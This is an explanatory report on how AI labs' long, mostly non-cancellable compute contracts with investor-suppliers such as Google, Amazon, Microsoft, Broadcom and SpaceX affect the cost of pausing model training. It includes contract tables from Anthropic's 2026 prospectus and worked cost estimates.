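# How AI labs' dependence on cloud suppliers that invest in them affects decisions to pause training

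## How did AI labs come to buy computing power from their own investors?

OpenAI and Anthropic, the American companies that make the AI chatbots ChatGPT and Claude, rent most of their compute (the chips, data centres and electric power that AI models run on) from a handful of larger technology companies. Several of these suppliers also own part of the lab they supply, resell its models and build rival ones. The arrangement began in 2019 with a deal between Microsoft and OpenAI, and by late 2026 it included most of the large makers of AI chips. This matters for AI safety because a lab that comes to think a model is dangerous may want to stop work on it, but has a reason to continue if it has promised to keep paying for compute.

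### Training, inference and rented machines

A lab trains a model in stages. In pretraining, chips process a very large amount of text and other data and adjust the model's weights, the billions or trillions of numbers that determine its outputs. *Partnerships Between Cloud Service Providers and AI Developers* (2025), a staff report of the US Federal Trade Commission, gives the example of Llama 3, which Meta pretrained on more than 15 trillion tokens, or roughly 11 trillion words. Later stages of training shape how the model behaves. In one of them, reinforcement learning from human feedback, people rank several of the model's answers and the lab trains it to give answers like the ones they prefer. Inference is running the finished model to answer users. The same kinds of chip can be used for both training and inference, so a lab has some freedom to shift capacity between them.

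Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, said in April 2024 that the frontier models then in training cost close to $1 billion each, and that he expected the cost to reach $5 billion or $10 billion in 2025 and 2026. Besides chips, a lab needs buildings, power, cooling and fast networks to link thousands of processors. Cloud companies, which rent out computers over the internet, already had these and were adding to them faster than any young company could. Microsoft's capital spending was $19 billion in one quarter of 2024, nearly all of it on cloud and AI.

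Some chips were also hard to get except through a cloud provider. Amazon and Google design their own AI processors, called Trainium and Tensor Processing Units (TPUs), respectively. At the time of the FTC staff's January 2025 report, labs could use these chips only through their owner's cloud. Even rented servers were scarce at times, and in 2023 some developers reportedly waited months for them.

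In *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, Belfield (2024) extended the trend to 2030 and projected a training run that needs tens of millions of high-end chips, five gigawatts of power and hundreds of billions of dollars of cumulative investment. At that scale, only the largest technology companies, and labs in "compute partnerships" with them, could stay at the frontier. The forecast assumes that more compute will keep producing better models, but the labs have acted as though it will.

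### From one partner to many, 2019–2026

In July 2019 Microsoft invested $1 billion in OpenAI and became its exclusive cloud provider. OpenAI (2019) said that its research needed a lot of money for computing, and that the obvious way to raise it was to build a product, but that doing so would have changed its focus. It decided instead to license some of its technology, with Microsoft as its preferred partner for selling it. Microsoft (2019) presented the deal as a way to extend Azure, its cloud business, into large-scale AI. In *Microsoft Invests $1 Billion in Partnership With Elon Musk's OpenAI*, Bass (2019) pointed out that the deal immediately gave Microsoft a prominent cloud customer.

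Greg Brockman, then OpenAI's chief technology officer, said that Microsoft's $1 billion investment in OpenAI was in cash (SiliconANGLE, 2019), although there was speculation that much of it would arrive as credit for Azure services. *Microsoft invests $1 billion in OpenAI*, a short repost of the news, cites a New York Times interview in which Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, said that much of the money would ultimately return to Microsoft. Both statements can be true, because OpenAI could use the cash to pay Microsoft for cloud services.

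Microsoft then built a supercomputer solely for OpenAI and in 2020 called it the largest ever built in a public cloud. After OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, Microsoft invested another $10 billion, and in January 2023 the two companies reaffirmed that Azure would run all of OpenAI's work. According to DW's *AI ecosystem's 'circular' investment* (2026), this arrangement became the template for later deals.

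Google and Amazon followed it with Anthropic. Google invested $550 million in 2023 and agreed in October of that year to add up to $2 billion. Amazon put in $4 billion and then, in November 2024, announced $4 billion more. With the second sum, Amazon's cloud arm became Anthropic's "primary training partner", and Anthropic undertook to train future models on Amazon's chips. The FTC staff collected the publicly reported figures as they stood in January 2025:

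| Partnership | Sum invested | Cloud spending promised by the lab |
|---|---|---|
| Microsoft and OpenAI | $13.75 billion | "Billions", with no exact figure |
| Amazon and Anthropic | $8 billion | At least $4 billion, leaving out any promise tied to the second $4 billion |
| Google and Anthropic | $2.55 billion | At least $3 billion |

Anthropic reportedly promised to spend more with Google than Google reportedly invested in it. The totals do not separate cash from cloud credit, so Brockman's remark about the first $1 billion cannot be assumed to apply to the rest. FTC staff gave this distinction less weight than the overall effect. Because the labs had to spend so much of the money with their investors, staff saw the cloud companies as investing, to a significant extent, by supplying computing power. One cloud company had said publicly that separate teams handled the investment and the cloud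 contract. But staff found internal documents in which several companies treated the two as linked, and one company listed the chance of a large cloud commitment first among its reasons for the partnership.

In 2025 the deals became much larger and involved new kinds of company. Global Finance's *AI's Financial Circle Game* describes a contract under which Oracle, an older software company with a growing cloud business, would supply OpenAI with $300 billion of compute over five years. It does not mention Oracle taking a stake in OpenAI. Nvidia, whose chips dominate the AI market, announced a plan to invest $100 billion in OpenAI while OpenAI acquired ten gigawatts of infrastructure. Capacity's *What is circular financing in AI infrastructure* (2026) counts this "up to $100 billion" among OpenAI's arrangements, but the figure is safer to read as an announced maximum, because at the end of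 2025 the two companies had not finalised the deal and Nvidia had told its shareholders that there was no assurance they would.

AMD, Nvidia's main rival in graphics chips, offered OpenAI a stake in AMD instead of investing in OpenAI. It gave OpenAI warrants, which are rights to buy AMD's shares at a nominal price, and OpenAI agreed to use AMD's chips. Anthropic made a more conventional deal with Microsoft and Nvidia. Together they agreed to invest about $15 billion in Anthropic, and Anthropic agreed to spend about $30 billion on Microsoft's cloud and Nvidia's chips.

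In March 2026 the chip company Broadcom agreed to accept up to $42 billion of Anthropic's notes, a form of debt, in place of rent on chips. Rijo (2026), in *Anthropic IPO exhibits show 9% interest on Broadcom's $42bn chip notes*, quotes a clause under which Anthropic can never draw the money as cash, so Anthropic can use it only for Broadcom's equipment.

Anthropic published that agreement because it was preparing to go public. Its prospectus also disclosed a large contract with SpaceX, Elon Musk's rocket company, which also has an AI business. Mint's *Anthropic's IPO prospectus by the head-spinning numbers* notes that some of the suppliers in the prospectus were investors or about to become investors, but doesn't say whether SpaceX is one. When Anthropic went public in November 2026, seven companies in the supply chain agreed to buy a further $26 billion of shares alongside the offering.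 Mint's *Anthropic IPO* lists them as AMD, Broadcom, Google, Micron, Microsoft, Nvidia and the chip manufacturer TSMC. Nvidia's share was $10 billion.

The listing has also made more evidence available about Anthropic than about OpenAI. Anthropic has had to publish contracts, although with prices and many targets blacked out. *Anthropic IPO raises $107.3 billion, surpassing SpaceX's record debut* (Mascarenhas and Lipschultz) reports that OpenAI does not plan to go public before 2027. Outsiders know the terms of OpenAI's contracts mostly from announcements and press reports.

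### Circular financing

In these deals, usually called circular financing, a supplier funds a customer, and the customer spends the money on the supplier's products.

Suppose a cloud company pays a lab $1 for new shares, and the lab agrees to spend all of it on that company's servers. The lab trains a model and pays the cloud company $1 for the servers, which the cloud company records as revenue. If running the servers cost 60 cents in electricity and wear, the cloud company has given up 60 cents of resources for shares it valued at $1, and it can report a dollar of sales that its own investment made possible. The lab has a model and a new part-owner, and has spent the dollar it raised. If the cloud company had paid for the shares with credit for its servers, the lab would have ended up in the same place without any cash changing hands.

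Actual deals are usually more complicated than an investor getting its own money back as revenue. Anthropic promised Microsoft and Nvidia about two dollars of spending for every dollar they invested, so the second dollar has to come from paying users, new shareholders or lenders. The money can also pass through other companies. Nvidia owns about 5 per cent of CoreWeave, which buys AI chips from Nvidia and rents them out. OpenAI rents from CoreWeave and, according to Global Finance, holds a stake in it worth about $350 million.

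Critics worry about the risks of this financing. Michael Burry, an investor known for betting against the US housing market before 2008, has compared Nvidia's support for its customers' purchases to practices at Enron, the energy company that collapsed in 2001. Andrew Odlyzko, a mathematician at the University of Minnesota who studies financial bubbles, told Global Finance that the big danger was slower growth than people expect, which could make Nvidia's order book collapse. He said the same had happened to some telecom companies in the early 2000s. According to Capacity, the Bank for International Settlements, which serves central banks, named this kind of financing in its 2026 annual report as one of the three biggest risks to financial stability.

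Defenders of these deals start from the scarcity of computing power. Advanced chips are hard to secure and data centres take years to build, so a lab that wants capacity later has to commit early, and a supplier asked to build for one customer wants some assurance that the customer will be able to pay. Anthropic says in its prospectus that it "significantly underestimated" its past needs, and that the shortage held back the development and release of its products. Suppliers are also well placed to judge whether a lab will be able to pay. Bryan Routledge, a finance professor at Carnegie Mellon University, argues that a lab can explain its technology more easily to a chip or cloud company than to an ordinary lender. Jan Frederik Slijkerman, who follows the technology sector for the bank ING, told DW that he does not regard the deals as financial engineering and that genuine demand appears to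 support the wider investment.

There is good evidence of customer demand for Anthropic, at least. Observer's *Dario Amodei Undeterred by Claude's Growing Costs as Anthropic Begins IPO Journey* (2026) reports revenue of $33.2 billion for the first nine months of 2026. Suppliers' investments do not count as revenue, so the charge that Anthropic's whole business is investors' money returning to them looks wrong. But strong demand does not make a pause easy. Where capacity is scarce, a lab that gives some up during a pause may struggle to get it back, and a lab that needs its revenue to cover fixed bills can less afford to interrupt it.

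### One company, several roles

An investor-supplier is a company that sells compute to a lab and also holds, or has agreed to buy, a financial stake in it. Many also compete with the lab, resell its models or buy from it. Google will own about 13 per cent of Anthropic after the listing, rents cloud capacity to the lab, and builds the Gemini models, which compete with Claude. Amazon invests in Anthropic and in 2025 built a data centre in Indiana for the lab's exclusive use. It also resells Anthropic's models through Bedrock, its service for renting access to models, which the delivery company DoorDash uses to run a voice assistant on Claude. A supplier can also be a customer, because the partnerships allow cloud companies to build a lab's models into their own products. In a summary of its report, the FTC wrote of a "triple position as an investor, intermediary, and market participant".

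These roles give a supplier mixed interests in a pause. If a lab stopped training a model for three months, the supplier's shares in the lab might lose value, and it would wait longer for a new model to resell. Its own AI team might welcome the chance to catch up, and its data centre business might lose little if the lab kept paying. Anthropic warns in its prospectus that cloud providers could favour their own models in pricing, placement or access to compute, as NDTV Profit's *Anthropic S-1 Confronts Doomsday* reports. A supplier that owns shares may still have no vote. Anthropic's *Amendment No. 2 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) describes a class of non-voting stock held mainly by "strategic business partners".

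Google DeepMind, by contrast, belongs to the company that supplies its computing power. Google bought DeepMind, then a London start-up, in 2014, reportedly for more than $500 million, and the team now builds Gemini with Google's chips and data centres. If DeepMind halts a training run, Google still pays for the machines, but it can use them for other products or rent them to cloud customers. Data centre owners usually have this option. One cloud company noted in an internal document that it could resell or use the capacity built for its partner lab if the lab ran out of money. Whether a lab that rents computing power can do the same depends on its contract.

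The contrast has limits. A parent company wants a return on its data centres, so it may press its lab to keep training. The largest companies also rent some of their computing power. Capacity puts Meta's contracts with CoreWeave and Nebius, which both rent out AI chips, at up to $62 billion in total. Forlini (2026), in *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute*, reports that Anthropic plans to set up its own data centres, which would let it stop renting from some companies but leave it with fixed costs of its own.

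In September 2026 Amodei wrote that AI companies must improve their models more slowly. Two months later his company's amended prospectus listed $900.9 billion in purchase commitments and leases, nearly all for compute and infrastructure. The question is whether these commitments make it harder for a lab to pause. A pause here can mean halting one training run or one stage of training, suspending a model's use inside the company, or delaying its public release, and each would leave a different share of that capacity idle.

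## What have the labs promised to pay, and can they cancel?

Anthropic must pay most of its large suppliers whether or not it uses what they provide, and it can usually end a contract early only if the supplier fails to perform. The main exception is its contract with SpaceX, which Anthropic can end on 90 days' notice from early 2027. OpenAI has announced commitments on a similar scale, but most of the terms for ending them are not public.

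Anthropic listed $900.9 billion in payment commitments in its prospectus amendment of 10 November 2026, of which $70.7 billion is due in the year to 30 September 2027, according to Observer. Business Today's *Anthropic IPO: AI firm prices shares at $83* (2026) reports that more than $450 billion is due by 2030 and about as much again by 2045. These sums may have changed slightly since, because a final prospectus follows the amendments and the registration took effect on 18 November (Anthropic, 2026).

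Under a take-or-pay contract, the buyer pays a minimum whether or not it uses the capacity. If the commitment is also non-cancellable, the buyer cannot end it early except for causes such as a serious breach by the supplier. Anthropic's contracts with Google, Amazon and Microsoft are both take-or-pay and non-cancellable.

### Anthropic's contracts by supplier

Most of the terms below come from the Tom's Hardware article *Anthropic's IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D*, which covers the 26 October prospectus supplier by supplier. The minimum for Google is the higher figure that Infobae, an Argentine news site, reported from the 2 November amendment.

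| Supplier | Sum | Period | Payment due without use? | Grounds for ending early |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Google (TPUs) | At least $121.3 billion | April 2026 to July 2033 | Yes | Serious breach that Google fails to fix |
| Amazon (cloud services, including Trainium chips) | At least $110 billion | May 2026 to April 2036 | Yes | Serious breach that Amazon fails to fix |
| Microsoft (Azure, with Nvidia chips) | At least $44.9 billion | November 2026 to May 2033 | Yes | Serious breach that Microsoft fails to fix; capacity it does not deliver |
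| Broadcom (leased TPUs) | About $161.2 billion in rent, before interest | Five-year leases, some from 2026 and more from 2027 | Yes | Default |
| SpaceX (Nvidia chips) | Up to $120.5 billion | Into 2029 | Monthly fees until the contract ends | 90 days' notice from either side, once initial periods end in January and March 2027 |
| Nscale (Nvidia chips) | Up to $44.6 billion | Into 2033 | Only for capacity that Nscale has delivered and Anthropic has accepted | Missed delivery or availability targets; serious breach |
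| Lambda (Nvidia chips) | About $41.3 billion | Into 2034 | Not stated | Either side can end $34.9 billion of it if Lambda does not secure a building in time; otherwise missed delivery or serious breach by Lambda |
| AMD (AMD chips) | Expected to exceed $20 billion, with no fixed sum | First chips in 2027 | Not stated | Serious breach by AMD |

Nscale and Lambda are smaller companies that rent out AI chips. Anthropic also has a $50 billion deal with a similar company, Fluidstack. WTOP News' *Anthropic, Microsoft announce new AI data center projects* (2025) describes the deal as a plan for new data centres in Texas and New York. The announcement listed no grounds for ending the deal.

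Apart from SpaceX's notice clause, nearly every ground for cancelling in the last column is something the supplier does or fails to do. None is a decision by Anthropic that a model is too dangerous to keep training. Anthropic can stop a training run whenever it likes, but stopping does not release it from these contracts.

### Why the published totals differ

Since September 2026, reported totals for Anthropic's commitments have ranged from $417 billion to $900.9 billion. Anthropic signed new contracts in those weeks, but much of the difference comes from what each total includes.

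| Total | Origin | What it counts |
|---|---|---|
| $417 billion | Press accounts of the October prospectus | Agreements with compute providers, without a further $125–150 billion of chips for 2028–2031 |
| $518 billion | Confidential draft, reported in September | Six suppliers, with SpaceX at its maximum |
| $782–807 billion | Journalists' own sums from the October prospectus | All the deals in the prospectus with a stated or estimated sum, including the chips for 2028–2031 |
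| $895.4 billion | Amendment of 2 November | Purchase commitments and leases, without the chips for 2028–2031 |
| $900.9 billion | Amendment of 10 November | Purchase commitments and leases |

CNA's *Anthropic's $518 billion AI buildout hinges largely on deals*, a Reuters report on the confidential draft, lists $111.1 billion for Google, $110 billion for Amazon, $31.4 billion for Microsoft, $161.2 billion for Broadcom, up to $84.5 billion for SpaceX and about $20 billion for AMD. These add up to $518.2 billion. Anthropic told investors that about 80 per cent of the total was non-cancellable or payable regardless of use. Google, Amazon, Microsoft and Broadcom account for that share, so the flexible commitments were those to SpaceX and AMD.

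UA.News' *Anthropic commits to spend up to $567 billion on computing capacity*, a summary of a Fortune article, dates the $417 billion to 31 December 2025, but that date looks doubtful. Tom's Hardware puts Anthropic's minimum purchase commitments at about $55 billion at the end of 2025, excluding equipment leases, and most of the large contracts in the first table date from April 2026 or later. It is safer to treat the $417 billion as a partial total from the October prospectus.

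Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) left the line for total commitments blank and carried the usual notice that it was incomplete and might change. Journalists added up the commitments themselves and got totals as high as $807 billion. IBTimes UK's *Anthropic's IPO Filing Reveals AI Computing Commitments Through 2045* attributes that number to MarketWatch, and The Indian Express' *What Anthropic's IPO filing reveals about its soaring revenues* attributes it to the New York Times. Both articles caution that the total mixes firm commitments with conditional ones. The $110 billion for Amazon is a minimum and the $120.5 billion for SpaceX is a maximum, so their sum is neither the least nor the most that Anthropic might pay.

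On 2 November, Anthropic published its own total of $895.4 billion. The stated sums for the seven suppliers in the first table (all except AMD) add up to $643.8 billion, so roughly $250 billion must come from other commitments. The Fluidstack deal would explain $50 billion of that. Leases on buildings and interest on equipment leases may explain more.

In the same amendment, Anthropic disclosed both the $895.4 billion aggregate and a figure of about $320 billion in obligations, nearly all of them purchase commitments, according to the National Law Review's *Anthropic's S-1*. The most likely reason for the gap is accounting. Companies generally report a lease separately until the equipment or building is ready for use, and Broadcom is due to deliver most of its machines from 2027. The smaller figure would also exclude contracts Anthropic signed after the accounting date of 30 September. Someone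 could accurately quote $320 billion to make the commitments look modest.

Even the largest totals exclude another $150–175 billion that Anthropic estimated it might pay under arrangements with no fixed sum. These arrangements include the chips for 2028–2031, for which payment depends on how much capacity suppliers make available.

Of the $895.4 billion, $213.8 billion (24 per cent) was subject to termination rights or to conditions not yet met, such as financing, sites or regulatory approvals. Muppidi and Huang, in *Future in motion*, describe the full sum as money Anthropic has committed and "largely cannot back out of", which is fair for the other three quarters.

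Anthropic could choose to save only part of the $213.8 billion. If Lambda fails to find a building, $34.9 billion of its contract can fall away, but pausing training would not let Anthropic use that clause. The same is true of clauses that apply when a supplier lacks a permit or loan. In the first table, only the SpaceX contract lets Anthropic leave at will. If Anthropic counted that contract at its maximum, it would make up more than half of the conditional sum.

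### Google and Amazon: paying the difference

Under its cloud contracts, Anthropic buys services as it goes along but commits to buying at least a certain amount by a certain date. "If our actual spend falls short, we must pay Google the difference," the company wrote in the draft that Reuters saw, and it said similar terms apply to Amazon.

If Anthropic had bought $100 billion of services from Google by July 2033, it would still owe the $21.3 billion shortfall from its minimum and would receive no computing for it. Spread evenly, the minimums come to about $16.5 billion a year for Google, $11 billion for Amazon and $6.8 billion for Microsoft. Actual payments will start lower and grow as the suppliers deliver more capacity.

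The minimum spend should not depend on how Anthropic uses the servers. If Anthropic halted a training run and used the same chips to answer customers' requests, the spending would presumably still count. The clause becomes expensive only if Anthropic needs less computing overall.

The period over which a contract measures a shortfall also matters. According to reports on the prospectus, each contract has one minimum for its whole term. If that is the only minimum, Anthropic could buy less for three months, buy more later and owe nothing extra. Yearly or quarterly minimums would take away that freedom, and outsiders cannot rule them out because Anthropic blacked out many of the targets in the contracts it published.

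Anthropic can cancel these contracts only for the supplier's "uncured material breach". In ordinary contract law, a material breach is a failure serious enough to undermine the bargain, and it is uncured if the party at fault was notified and has not fixed it. A short outage would probably not qualify. Microsoft's contract also lets Anthropic cancel blocks of capacity that Microsoft does not deliver.

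Anthropic is obliged to pay for compute, but its customers can leave at any time, according to Kahn (2026) in *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute*. Sales billed by usage made up 79 per cent of Anthropic's revenue in the first nine months of 2026. A pause in training would not by itself reduce those sales, but a pause that delayed a new model might, and Anthropic would still owe the same minimum payments.

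### Broadcom: renting the machines

Broadcom helps make Google's TPUs. In April 2026, Anthropic (2026) announced an agreement with Google and Broadcom for "multiple gigawatts" of new TPU capacity starting in 2027, but did not give a price. The prospectus later put the rent on Broadcom equipment at about $161.2 billion.

A lease differs from a cloud contract because Anthropic takes on particular machines for a fixed time. UA.News' *Anthropic discloses $895.4 billion in data center commitments*, another summary of Fortune's reporting, describes how one such arrangement works. In October 2026 Bank of America, Citi, Morgan Stanley and the investment firm Blackstone agreed to finance a newly created company in a deal worth $63 billion. That company will buy chips and networking equipment from Broadcom and lease them to Anthropic, with deliveries from 2027. The rent repays the lenders. (Broadcom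 has also guaranteed part of the lenders' money, besides accepting notes in place of some of the rent.)

The lease is so rigid because of the lenders. Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI trends, explains that a long lease gives lenders predictable payments, and the equipment serves as collateral they can sell if the payments stop. If Anthropic could return the machines whenever it slowed down, the lenders would have to find another user for them, which might be hard. Andrew Giudici of the credit rating agency KBRA told Fortune that TPUs are harder to lease again than Nvidia's chips because fewer customers can use them.

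Neither Anthropic nor Broadcom can cancel the leases except in a default, which means that one side has broken the agreement, usually by not paying. Defaulting would be a poor way for a lab to slow down, because the other side could pursue what it is owed and the lab would struggle to borrow for anything else after defaulting on a lease this large.

The lease is also less flexible than the cloud minimums. If Anthropic uses few Google services this quarter, it may be able to use more later and still reach the minimum, but rent covers a machine for a particular period, so Anthropic cannot make up a month in which the machine stood idle. If all the Broadcom leases ran at once, the rent would average about $32 billion a year before interest, nearly twice the yearly average for Google.

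Under a strategy it calls Anthropic Direct, Anthropic leases computing equipment, including chips, and pays other companies to provide sites and power and to run the data centres day to day. If it wanted to shrink, it would have to deal with the owners of the buildings as well as the owners of the equipment.

### SpaceX: 90 days' notice

SpaceX signed its first contract with Anthropic in May 2026. IT之家's *Anthropic 与 SpaceX 签署最高 845 亿美元算力协议*, a Chinese report on both companies' filings, says the contract covered two of SpaceX's data centres, Colossus 1 and Colossus 2. Anthropic agreed to pay $1.25 billion a month until May 2029, with lower fees in the first two months. SpaceX told its investors that the deal was a way to earn money from unused computing capacity.

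Later agreements made the contract much larger. Hindustan Times' *Anthropic's IPO filing warns of catastrophic AI risks to humanity* quotes the prospectus as giving a maximum of $120.5 billion, with fees of about $3.1 billion a month once SpaceX delivers everything, which Anthropic expects in December 2026.

Anthropic cannot leave the contract until January 2027 for some of the capacity and March 2027 for the rest. After that, either company can end the arrangement with 90 days' notice. If Anthropic gave notice at the end of March 2027, its payments would stop around the end of June. By then it would have paid at most about $22 billion, or seven months of full fees starting in December 2026. That is the firm commitment in a contract listed in the tallies at $120.5 billion. By April 2027, leaving would cost three months' fees, about $9.3 billion.

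A contract's total value is a poor guide to how long Anthropic must keep paying. Anthropic can stop paying within a few months under the $120.5 billion contract, but under the Broadcom lease, which is of similar size at $161.2 billion, it may have to pay rent for five years on machines it no longer wants.

Part of the reason may be that SpaceX built its data centres for its own AI work and had capacity to spare, so it had less need for a long commitment from a customer to justify building them. It can also take the capacity back for its own models. A notice clause that either side can use is a risk for Anthropic, because SpaceX could end the supply while Anthropic still wanted to train.

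Anthropic says in its prospectus that compute bought at short notice typically costs more per unit. It bought $5 billion of short-term compute in the third quarter of 2026, when demand exceeded the capacity it had under contract. *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute* (Rijo, 2026) links that spending to the company's move from an operating profit of $974 million in the second quarter to a loss in the third. A lab could stay free to pause by renting all its compute on short terms, but it would pay more each month and could not be sure of getting the capacity.

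### What changed during 2026

Companies rewrite these contracts often. So far, the changes that Anthropic has disclosed have mostly made them bigger.

Anthropic's minimum purchase commitments, excluding equipment leases, rose from about $55 billion at the end of 2025 to $265.6 billion at the end of June 2026. AllMind's *Anthropic IPO Preview* records an original commitment to Microsoft of $30 billion in November 2025, which rose to $31.4 billion in the September draft and $44.9 billion in the October prospectus. The minimum owed to Google rose from $111.1 billion in September to $114.5 billion in October and $121.3 billion in November. The monthly fee to SpaceX more than doubled between May and the October prospectus. The minimum owed to Amazon stayed at $110 billion throughout the autumn.

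This shows that suppliers will reopen a contract within months when a lab wants more compute. Anthropic has disclosed no attempt to negotiate a reduction, so it is unclear whether suppliers would do the same for a lab that wants less. They would have less incentive, because agreeing to a lower minimum means giving up a sale. A supplier might still agree if other customers were waiting for the capacity, and compute was scarce in late 2026.

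### OpenAI's commitments

OpenAI has published no prospectus, and its announcements give sums of money or gigawatts of power but seldom the conditions for leaving.

After Microsoft's exclusivity ended in 2025, OpenAI announced more than $1 trillion in infrastructure obligations within the year, WTOP News reports. Many were connected with Stargate, OpenAI's data centre project with Oracle and the Japanese investment company SoftBank. The announcements differed in how binding they were. A signed contract binds both sides, while a letter of intent usually sets out a plan that either side can still drop.

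| Supplier | What the companies announced or the press reported | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Oracle | $300 billion of compute over five years | Reported contract; grounds for ending not public |
| Microsoft | A further $250 billion of Azure services, announced in October 2025 | Signed, according to the companies; grounds for ending not public |
| Amazon | $38 billion over seven years, announced in November 2025, and $100 billion more in 2026 | Signed and then enlarged; grounds for ending not public |
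| Nvidia | Up to $100 billion of investment as OpenAI acquires ten gigawatts of infrastructure | Letter of intent; not final at the end of 2025 |
| AMD | Purchases of AMD's chips, with rights to buy AMD shares | Signed; grounds for ending not public |
| Broadcom | Financing for the production of OpenAI's own chips | Reportedly depends on a purchase by Microsoft |

OpenAI's clearest renegotiation in 2026 was with Amazon. The Decoder reported in May that OpenAI had raised its commitment to Amazon's cloud by $100 billion. Anthropic's contract changes were also increases.

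The suppliers' accounts offer some confirmation that OpenAI has signed large contracts. Cloud companies report a backlog, which is contracted sales they have not yet delivered or booked as revenue. It would not normally include a letter of intent. According to The Decoder, OpenAI and Anthropic accounted for about half of the combined $2 trillion backlog at Amazon, Microsoft, Google and Oracle. But a backlog figure does not show whether a customer can cancel or how much it would owe if it did.

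Anthropic's contract with Google suggests how far a reported sum can be from the binding one. In May 2026, Reuters' *Anthropic commits to $200B Google cloud deal with chip capacity* (2026) cited a report by The Information, a technology news outlet, that Anthropic had committed to spend $200 billion with Google over five years. Anthropic later disclosed a minimum of $121.3 billion over more than seven years. Both figures could be accurate, because the first covered cloud services and chips, and Anthropic expects to receive some of Google's chips under other agreements. But an estimate of the cost of a pause based on the May report would have assumed payments to Google of $40 billion a year, more than twice the average minimum. Most of the sums reported for OpenAI are also not confirmed minimums, and they could be as far from the binding amounts.

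Current spending is far below the announced totals. The Decoder reports that OpenAI expected to spend around $45 billion on servers in 2026, most of it with Microsoft. At that rate, spending $1 trillion would take more than 20 years, so most of the money is due in later years and for data centres that suppliers have yet to finish. Some of Anthropic's contracts lapse if a supplier misses a deadline. If OpenAI's do too, it may be able to withdraw more easily from unfinished data centres than from capacity it already uses.

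Some of the plans also depend on other companies. The Information reported in 2026 that Broadcom would finance the production of OpenAI's chips only if Microsoft agreed to buy about 40 per cent of them. It described an $18 billion financing problem, and Broadcom's shares fell. If Microsoft declined, OpenAI could lose this capacity without having decided to slow down.

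## What does a pause cost a lab that has promised to pay?

A training pause of a few weeks would probably cost Anthropic little, because it has more demand than it can meet and could use many of the idle chips to serve customers. A pause of many months could cost far more, because most of its revenue comes from models less than six months old. Either way, it would still owe its suppliers most of what it would have owed if it had kept training, so the size of its compute bill is a poor guide to what a pause would cost.

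### Two ways to count the cost

The cash account measures what a lab pays during a pause for chips that do nothing:

wasted payment = P × s × (1 − r) × T

A pause wastes P × s × (1 − r) × T, where P is the rate at which the lab pays for compute, s is the share of its capacity that the pause leaves idle, r is the share of that idle capacity the lab uses for other work, and T is the length of the pause. For example, if a lab pays $100 million a week, pauses for four weeks a training run that used half its chips, and finds other work for half of the idle chips, it wastes $100 million.

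The decision account compares what happens if the lab pauses with what happens if it continues. Under a take-or-pay contract the lab owes the same payment either way, so the payment drops out of the comparison:

cost of pausing = profit lost through a later model + any financing penalty − income from redeployed chips

A financing penalty is the extra interest a lab pays, or the funding it loses, when it misses a target in a loan or investment agreement. "Profit lost" means what the model would have earned, without subtracting the training compute, which the lab has to pay for whether or not it pauses.

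A pause costs the lab the earnings it gives up, and the wasted compute should not be added to them. Suppose six more weeks of training would use $3 billion of compute and add $5 billion to the lab's later earnings. If the lab continues, it ends up $2 billion ahead. If it pauses and leaves the chips idle, it still pays for them and ends up $3 billion behind, so the pause costs it $5 billion. Adding the $3 billion of wasted compute to the $5 billion of lost earnings would give $8 billion, but that counts the $3 billion twice, because part of the lost earnings would have paid for the compute. If customers paid $1 billion to use the chips during the pause, the cost would fall to $4 billion.

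The cash account still shows how much a fixed contract adds to the cost of pausing. If the same lab could stop paying when it stopped training, it would break even during a pause instead of losing $3 billion, and the pause would cost it only $2 billion compared with continuing to train. The fixed contract removes that $3 billion saving, which would have offset some of the lost earnings. Long commitments therefore make a pause less attractive even to a lab that can easily afford them.

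### Six weeks at Anthropic's rate of payment

Anthropic owes $70.7 billion in the year to 30 September 2027, or about $8.1 billion every six weeks if spread evenly. It would waste the whole amount only if every chip stood idle, meaning it had stopped serving customers as well as training.

If 40 per cent of the capacity trains models, a six-week halt to training would idle about $3.3 billion of it. If Anthropic put three quarters of that idle capacity to other use, the waste would be about $0.8 billion. Both shares are assumptions, and the table shows results for other values.

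| Share of capacity the pause idles | Waste if none is reused | Waste if half is reused | Waste if three quarters is reused |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | $1.6 billion | $0.8 billion | $0.4 billion |
| 40% | $3.3 billion | $1.6 billion | $0.8 billion |
| 66% | $5.4 billion | $2.7 billion | $1.3 billion |

The last row uses the best public estimate of how Anthropic divides its compute. Anthropic spent $8.95 billion on compute and infrastructure in the first half of 2026. Tom's Hardware calculated from the prospectus that at most 27 per cent of that spending went to serving paying customers and at most 7 per cent to free access to Claude. That leaves at least 66 per cent for training, research and Anthropic's own use of its models. A year earlier, serving customers had taken up to 44 per cent.

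The 66 per cent figure is probably too high for most pauses. It includes small research experiments and the work that Anthropic's staff do with Claude, which could continue while a large training run was paused. A lab might also halt the pretraining of one model but continue reinforcement learning on another. For a halt to all large training runs, 40 per cent is a reasonable assumption, but nobody outside Anthropic can check it because the company does not disclose how it divides compute between these uses.

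Anthropic's payments are also rising. Compute and infrastructure cost it 58 per cent of its revenue in the third quarter of 2026, according to Observer. That is about $9.8 billion for the quarter, or $39 billion a year, and at that rate a six-week pause would cost $4.5 billion instead of $8.1 billion. The same pause will waste more money in 2027 as suppliers deliver more machines. If the pause lasted longer than about three months, Anthropic could reduce the payments from early 2027 by giving notice to SpaceX.

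OpenAI reportedly expected to spend about $45 billion on servers in 2026, or about $5.2 billion every six weeks. With the same assumed shares as in the Anthropic example, a six-week halt to training would waste about $0.5 billion. This assumes that OpenAI would have to pay for servers it didn't use, but it isn't publicly known whether it would.

### Moving chips from training to inference

Chips used for training earn nothing until the model is ready, while those running a finished model can earn money the same day. Anthropic says in its prospectus that it has "consistently operated in a compute-constrained environment", with more customer demand than it can serve. It also manages its compute as one shared pool. If it halted a training run, it could therefore give some of the chips to waiting customers or raise existing customers' usage limits.

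In the first half of 2026, Anthropic earned $16.3 billion in revenue and spent $2.4 billion on inference for paying customers, so each dollar of that compute brought in almost $7 on average. But Anthropic can't expect the same return on every chip a pause frees. In the example above, it reuses about $2.4 billion of training compute over six weeks. At the average return, this would bring in nearly $17 billion, as much as the whole company earned in the third quarter. So much unmet demand is very unlikely to exist at current prices.

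Even at a tenth of the average return, the redeployed chips would earn about $1.7 billion, roughly twice the $0.8 billion counted as wasted in the example.

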